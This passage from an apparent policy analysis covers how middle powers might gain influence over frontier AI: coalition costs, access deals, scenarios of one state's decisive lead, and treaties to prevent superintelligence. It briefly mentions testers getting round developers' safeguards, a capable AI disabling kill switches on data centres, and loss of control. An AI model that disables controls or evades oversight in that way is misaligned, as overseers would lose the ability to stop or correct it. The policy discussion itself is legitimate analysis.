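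Anton Leicht's project is much more ambitious. A company would hire leading engineers, give them as much computing power as they needed and keep politicians at a distance, with one senior envoy from each country. Leicht compares it to a warplane, which a state buys for the capability and not to make money. The company would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell-class processors. At the power per chip planned for Loughton in Essex, the processors would draw 6.5 gigawatts. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $260 billion, or about half of the estimated $500 billion budget, which makes that estimate look reasonable. But Leicht thinks the project will probably not happen.

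William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has suggested a US-led AI project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. Governments signed the Intelsat agreements, while telephone companies and agencies held the shares. The American company Comsat began with 61 per cent, and its share fell as others joined. Middle powers would get access to frontier AI for a fraction of what Leicht's proposal would cost, and without a dispute over chips. However, they would need a treaty that forbids Washington from suspending them, and the present administration has shown no interest in one.

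People use "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to mean very different things. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses it for a large research institution, which it estimated would cost the amount shown in the table. The European Commission has applied it to its gigafactories.

### Who would pay the $500 billion?

Suppose that all the members Leicht names take part and pay in proportion to their economies, which together produce about $37 trillion a year:

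- $500 billion / 4 = $125 billion a year
- $125 billion / $37 trillion ≈ 0.34 per cent of GDP

| | Payment per year | Share of the central budget | Compared with current AI programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $18 billion (€15 billion) | 2.9% | 1.5 times all public money for the EU's gigafactories |
| United Kingdom | $14 billion (£10.5 billion) | 0.8% | 15 times the AI package in the October Budget |
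| Japan | $14 billion (¥2.3 trillion) | 1.9% | 6 times Noetra's public money this fiscal year |
| Canada | $8 billion (C$11 billion) | 1.9% | 5 times the money announced with AI for All |
| South Korea | $6.4 billion (8.5 trillion won) | 1% | 1.8 times the state money for its frontier project |

The sizes of the economies and budgets are approximate. The German and Canadian percentages look high partly because states and provinces do much of the public spending there.

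These countries could afford it. As a share of GDP, the cost is a tenth of what NATO members have promised to spend on core defence by 2035. If only Canada and the EU took part, each would pay about 50% more. Leicht expects the cost to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay. The estimate dates from June, so the cost may already be $600 billion.

It is less clear that the money would buy a place at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI each spend $40 billion to $50 billion a year on compute, so the coalition would start with well over twice either company's budget. If their spending grew at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski expect for frontier costs, each company would match the coalition within 10 to 18 months, possibly before the coalition's first large data centre opened.

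### Lessons from Airbus, CERN and Galileo

Coalition supporters cite Airbus most often as a precedent. Brookings attributes its success to having a company responsible for delivery, with its own balance sheet and binding orders from its first customers. Brookings contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that set up an association to write standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Airbus also had time to catch up, since it was founded in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An airliner design sells for decades, while an AI model is out of date within a year.

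National divisions hurt even Airbus. Its A380 was about two years late, partly because German and French engineers used incompatible versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit. An AI coalition would start out more divided. EU members are competing to host up to seven AI gigafactories, and Brookings notes unresolved distrust over technology between Japan and South Korea.

CERN has kept its members together for seventy years by charging each according to its national income and giving each one vote on the council. But its annual budget is about an eightieth of what Leicht's project would spend, and it shares its discoveries with everyone, so a state that reads its papers without paying does no harm. A frontier model is valuable partly because others don't have it, so the project's members would have to decide who may use it for defence or sell it.

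Galileo shows how such rights can fail. The companies meant to share the cost failed to agree, so the EU had to take over the bill in 2007. Britain helped build Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces, then lost its part in the service when it left the EU. A coalition can therefore cut off its own members, and Britain in particular should want the exit terms in writing before it pays.

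### Free-riding and American retaliation

Each member would be tempted to let the others pay. Canada's share of Leicht's project is about 6 per cent, so the project could go ahead without it, and Canada might expect to buy access later. Brookings proposes to prevent this by tying access to contributions. That works while the models run on the coalition's own computers, but if the coalition publishes the weights, as Tapscott's preference for open models implies, anyone could use the models without contributing.

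Retaliation is a greater danger for Leicht's project than for the others. The United States could withhold the processors, as well as the AI coding tools that engineers at leading developers now use for much of their work. It could also impose tariffs or share less intelligence. Leicht proposes that the coalition respond by threatening to restrict supplies of Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, but South Korea would hesitate to threaten the country whose troops help defend it. Airbus survived American retaliation, including tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019. But it had been selling aircraft for 45 years by then, whereas a new AI company would face the pressure before it had a product.

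A joint purchasing programme would be harder to stop and would need much less new money. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. If they set aside 1 per cent of that for AI from coalition members, the orders would be worth €20 billion a year, twice the gigafactories' lifetime public funding. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea open such contracts to each other's companies. World trade rules restrict discrimination against other suppliers but allow exceptions for security.

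This would give Mistral, Noetra and the Korean developers customers outside their home countries, which another memorandum could not, but it would not produce a frontier model. Unlike the EU, Japan and South Korea have signed the San Francisco Declaration, so they would be the first to learn whether Washington considers such a programme "duplicative".

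## Can middle powers shape frontier AI, even if one state pulls far ahead?

Even joint purchasing would not give any government a say over the American models most of its citizens use. Influence over those models can mean changing what frontier developers build, how safely they release it, who may use it, or who profits from it.

| Influence over | Best result so far | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| What developers build | A promise in New Delhi to test models in more languages | No power to stop or change a training run |
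| How safely they release it | OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards that British testers had got round | Developers choose which findings to act on |
| Who gets access | British testers kept their early access in October 2026 | Ordinary users abroad had no protection in June |
| Who profits | Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers earn record sums | Customers look for other suppliers |

Sceptics usually have the top row in mind, and optimists the bottom one.

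### The sceptical case

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that outsiders can no longer steer how American and Chinese companies develop AI. The sceptical case has three premises: middle powers have no frontier developer at home, do not control the compute, and cannot bargain with Washington or Beijing as equals.

A government without an AI developer at home can only set conditions for selling in its market. Leicht accepts that this worked for EU privacy law, which officials negotiated while few politicians were paying attention. But a developer that dislikes an AI rule can now ask the US government for help. The best counterargument is that British testers got developers to change safeguards without any law, though this only works when the developer and the government want the same thing.

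Middle powers are also far behind in compute and in the money to buy it. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and accepts that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other chip producers do hold chokepoints, which Leicht agrees give them real leverage, but he thinks using it to halt AI development would be economically suicidal. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before others find new suppliers. Using it up on a dispute over one model's safeguards would be wasteful.

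Middle powers' weak bargaining position was evident on 19 November, when the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse. He also notes that the three presidents agreed on nothing significant, so the superpowers cannot easily settle matters alone. Tran replies that states such as Singapore and India gain influence by delaying decisions, siding with each power only on some issues, and brokering between rival sets of rules. Leicht points out in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025) that a superpower that treats its partners badly may push them towards its rival.

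These replies are fairly persuasive about access and technical standards, because the US government wants customers and allies. They are weak on training decisions, which it considers a domestic matter.

Leicht wants people who worry about AI safety to help middle powers prepare for the technology, for example by funding defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than campaign from abroad to constrain American companies. He thinks such campaigns make safety work less popular in Washington. This is good advice for most ministries, but it offers no protection if a developer loses control of a system before release, since the damage might spread faster than any national defence could respond.

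### Carnegie's four futures

How much influence middle powers need depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed planning around two variables. One is the speed of frontier progress, and the other is the frontier premium, which is the best models' lead over cheap or open ones. Combining the two gives four scenarios.

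In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few American companies learn to stop rivals from copying their models, the US lead over China grows, and security agencies push to limit distribution. The names of the other three scenarios suggest which combinations of progress and premium they describe, and the strategies listed for them are inferred from those two variables.

| Progress | Premium | Scenario | Best strategy |
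|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Hold something the United States needs, and use it to keep access |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Negotiate a place among the trusted users while there is time |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Reorganise companies and retrain workers quickly, using cheap models |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Spread AI through the economy and avoid costly national models |

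Winter-Levy notes that the variables are not fully independent, since progress that relies on huge amounts of compute may also favour the leading country. Speed can raise the premium in another way. If open models trail by a fixed number of months, the difference in ability is

2<sup>lag / doubling time</sup>

If open models lag the best models by five months and capabilities double every five months, the best models are twice as capable as the open ones. If the doubling time falls to two and a half months, they are four times as capable, even though the lag hasn't changed. A government that tracks only the lag could therefore miss a move towards Chokepoint World.

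Chokepoints are useful in nearly all of the four scenarios, but few countries have one, and building one takes decades. Winter-Levy also advises governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. That favours measures that are cheap and useful in every scenario, such as employing engineers who can judge foreign models and writing software that works with several of them. An open-weight reserve is worth less in Chokepoint World, where its models would soon be far behind.

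Governments that wait for certainty may act too late. Winter-Levy cites Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and China, which built electric-vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. Both examples are successes chosen with hindsight, however. Japan also made a large bet in 1982, on its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, but found few customers for them.

The framework also needs a political variable, because two leading states with the same technology could treat their partners very differently. Leicht distinguishes between leaders that see AI as a product like oil, to be sold to anyone who can pay, and leaders that see it as a weapon, to be shared only with trusted partners. In June 2026, the US government moved from the first view to the second and most of the way back within three weeks.

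### How one state could gain a decisive advantage

In the extreme version of Chokepoint World, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all other states even if they acted together. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and colleagues argue that this could happen once AI does most AI research. The state with the best AI would then also improve its AI fastest, so its lead could only grow.

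Whether it grows enough to be decisive depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader's AI has an ability of 1 and its rival's 0.8, so the leader is 25 per cent ahead. If doubling an AI's ability doubles the progress it makes each month, both grow at the same percentage rate and the leader stays 25 per cent ahead. But if doubling the ability quadruples the progress, the lead widens. With yearly progress equal to half the square of ability, a developer that starts at ability *a* reaches, after *t* years,

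ability = *a* / (1 − 0.5*at*)

| | Leader | Rival | Leader's ability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| After 1 year | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 times |
| After 1.8 years | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 times |

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments would slow the leader, and the rival could catch up by stealing or copying its methods.

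The leader would also have to turn better software into physical power. AI could design robots that build factories, which would make more robots. But mines and power stations take years to build, and other states would notice and might attack before it was too late. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks or even missiles against a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Few middle powers could threaten such attacks.

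*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that an AI race will end with one winner, a catastrophic loss of control over AI, or a major war. A middle power that allies with one side makes what the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the middle power's patron must win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a ruinous war and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If each step had a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the wager would have about a 24 per cent chance of success.

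### Could the gains still spread?

Forethought also warns that superintelligence could leave the United States producing 99 per cent of the world's output. But it sees reason for hope, because AI creates economic value only in combination with other things, such as factories, minerals, physical labour, expertise and established brands. Most of these are outside the United States, as are most customers. The inventors of general-purpose technologies have also often kept only a small part of the gains.

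How much of frontier AI's economic benefit reaches other countries depends heavily on competition among suppliers. Suppose American frontier models would raise the output of the world's factories by $100 billion a year and cost $10 billion a year to run, and three-quarters of those factories are outside the United States. A free open-weight model with the same running cost would raise output by $40 billion a year.

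| | Price of frontier AI | Factories keep | Suppliers' profit | Share of the net gain outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no alternative | $100 billion | $0 | $90 billion | 0% |
| One supplier, open model available | $70 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | 25% |
| Several competing suppliers | $15 billion | $85 billion | $5 billion | 71% |

In the middle row, the supplier can't charge more than $70 billion, because the factories could keep $30 billion by switching to the open model. A real monopolist would take less than the table shows, because it would not know what each customer could afford. With several suppliers, competition pushes the price down towards the running cost. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can compete for foreign customers only as long as Washington lets them sell abroad. If Washington restricted all three, or taxed their exports, those customers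 would in effect face a single supplier.

So far the evidence favours Forethought. Samsung and SK Hynix made more operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 than Anthropic would take in revenue in a year at its current rate. This may not last if AI becomes much more capable, because robots could replace foreign workers and AI could help American companies learn what foreign experts know. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, Leicht advised countries to ask what would remain scarce if intelligence became abundant, but warned that the United States would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut them out.

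The gains would also be unequal within a country. Factory owners might prosper while AI replaced their workers. The American government could tax its AI companies and compensate the people who lost out, but a middle power would have much less to tax if the profits went to companies in California.

### The case for lasting dependence

Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) gave the gloomier view its best-known statement in *The AI Divide*, published in *Foreign Affairs* four months before the June directive. They warned that middle powers could fall into "technological vassalage". In earlier technological revolutions, countries behind the frontier could catch up gradually. In AI, more compute produces better models, which attract more users, whose payments buy more compute, so the leaders' advantages compound. Meanwhile, job losses and AI-assisted crime reach even countries without access to the best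 systems. Winter-Levy and Leicht also write that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities as they do oil or weapons, which is true of closed models but not of open-weight ones.

They disagree with Forethought less than it seems, because they say that this outcome "is not inevitable" and recommend many of the same assets, including robotics, advanced manufacturing and chip equipment. But they pay more attention to how countries lose these assets. ASML has lasting leverage because its customers continually need its machines and expertise, but a country that sells its medical or industrial data may have nothing left to bargain with once the buyer has a copy. Foreign investors can also buy a robot maker or persuade a start-up to move. A middle power could therefore have the assets AI companies need and still end up dependent if its businesses sell them one at a time.

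In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that working closely with American developers would deepen Europe's capture rather than give it leverage, and disputes that frontier models are at the core of all economic value. Her argument is strongest if the frontier premium is small, because European industry could then use open models and keep its data. If the premium is large, Europe would lose a lot of growth by refusing to work with American developers, though working with them would still risk capture. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* leaves open whether middle powers' hopes of finding a niche are realistic, especially if advanced AI can be used to develop still better AI.

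### What would make the leading state keep its word?

All the proposed safeguards require a powerful state to behave well later, when it may no longer need its partners.

| Safeguard | Why the leading state might comply | When that reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to models | It needs the partner's chips, factories or custom | It can make or buy these elsewhere |
| Shares in AI companies | Its courts protect foreign investors | A security order or new tax overrides their rights |
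| Security alliance | It needs allies against a rival | The rival is no longer a threat |
| AI designed to respect other states | The system refuses orders to attack them | The state can retrain or replace the system |
| Agreement to prevent superintelligence | Other states would detect and punish a violation | It believes that victory is close |

Forethought wants middle powers to insist on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces. Stanford FSI suggests that the United States could offer assured access in exchange for safety and security commitments, but reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Without trust, the promise depends on the leverage each side has, and building data centres for American companies gives middle powers little. A deal that exchanges chips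 for access would hold best if both sides delivered in small instalments, so that neither could receive everything it was promised and then stop delivering.

Forethought also proposes a much harsher way to enforce such a deal, in which allies would have kill switches on American data centres and could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. But a leading state confident enough to break its promise would be very unlikely to have agreed to this, and a highly capable AI might find a way to disable the switches.

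Shares are the easiest of these safeguards to obtain, because any government can buy stock in a listed company. Norway's state fund already owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. If foreigners owned a fifth of the single supplier in the middle row of the earlier example, they would receive another $12 billion, and the portion of the gain going outside the United States would rise from 25 to 38 per cent. Owning shares does little to secure access, however, since a company must obey an export order whoever owns it. Ownership also depends on good relations. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves, though Washington would have far less reason to freeze a friendly country's assets.

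A security alliance gives the United States a stronger motive to share AI, because it needs Japan's bases and Dutch chipmaking machines more while China is close behind. Forethought proposes that middle powers support American foreign policy but be ready to turn to China if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security. For Japan or Taiwan, this would mean relying on the country they most need protection from, so the threat is barely credible. It is more credible from states farther from China. Nuclear weapons depend less on another state's goodwill, but among the richer middle powers only Britain, France and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal, have them.

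As a last resort, Forethought suggests building superintelligence that refuses to attack or subjugate other countries. To make this binding, the American government would have to give up the ability to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one. Forethought admits that this could seem insane to the United States and would be very hard to verify. More modestly, allies could ask now to see the rules for AI systems the American government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

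### A middle-power agreement to prevent superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Amadori and colleagues, proposes a binding agreement to stop the race before any state wins it, which middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. If a state outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly tighten export controls, then move to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, arguing that such research was equivalent to an armed attack. Most governments would probably reject that reading of international law.

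The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand together produce nearly a third of world output but have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. Adding India would take them past the population threshold. Without India, they would need roughly Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico combined. But India has just signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, while Indonesia and Brazil helped found China's AI organisation.

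This safeguard relies on penalties, whereas the others ask the leading state for a promise in advance. It also relies on the hope that each superpower would eventually join to avoid being the last one isolated. Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take, but thinks it politically impossible, because it has no way out once it begins and rewards any member that defects. Washington could, for example, offer a single member tariff relief or access to a new model. According to the paper itself, even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach.

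The members would also suffer from the first day. If they cut imports of American AI enough to hurt the developers, they would harm their own businesses indefinitely, as the June directive did for 18 days. Voters would accept that only if they greatly feared superintelligence, but Stanford FSI found that debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic risks. Most governments saw the June episode as a warning about American control, and few discussed what the models could do.

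An agreement led by the superpowers would need less sacrifice from everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt superintelligence development, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement and could verify each other's compliance. MIRI argues that not every country would need to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter most violations.

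Beijing's response would be uncertain. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang (2026) finds that Chinese officials oppose a slowdown, but that the country's technology and policy experts are sceptical rather than hostile, much like their American counterparts. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact could test whether Beijing or Washington would accept outside checks, a much smaller step than a halt.

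MIRI's draft would let the two leading states add other states with "specific leverage over AI development" to the governing council. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could claim seats on that basis. Taiwan has the strongest claim, but China would almost certainly refuse to serve on the council with Taiwan as a member state.
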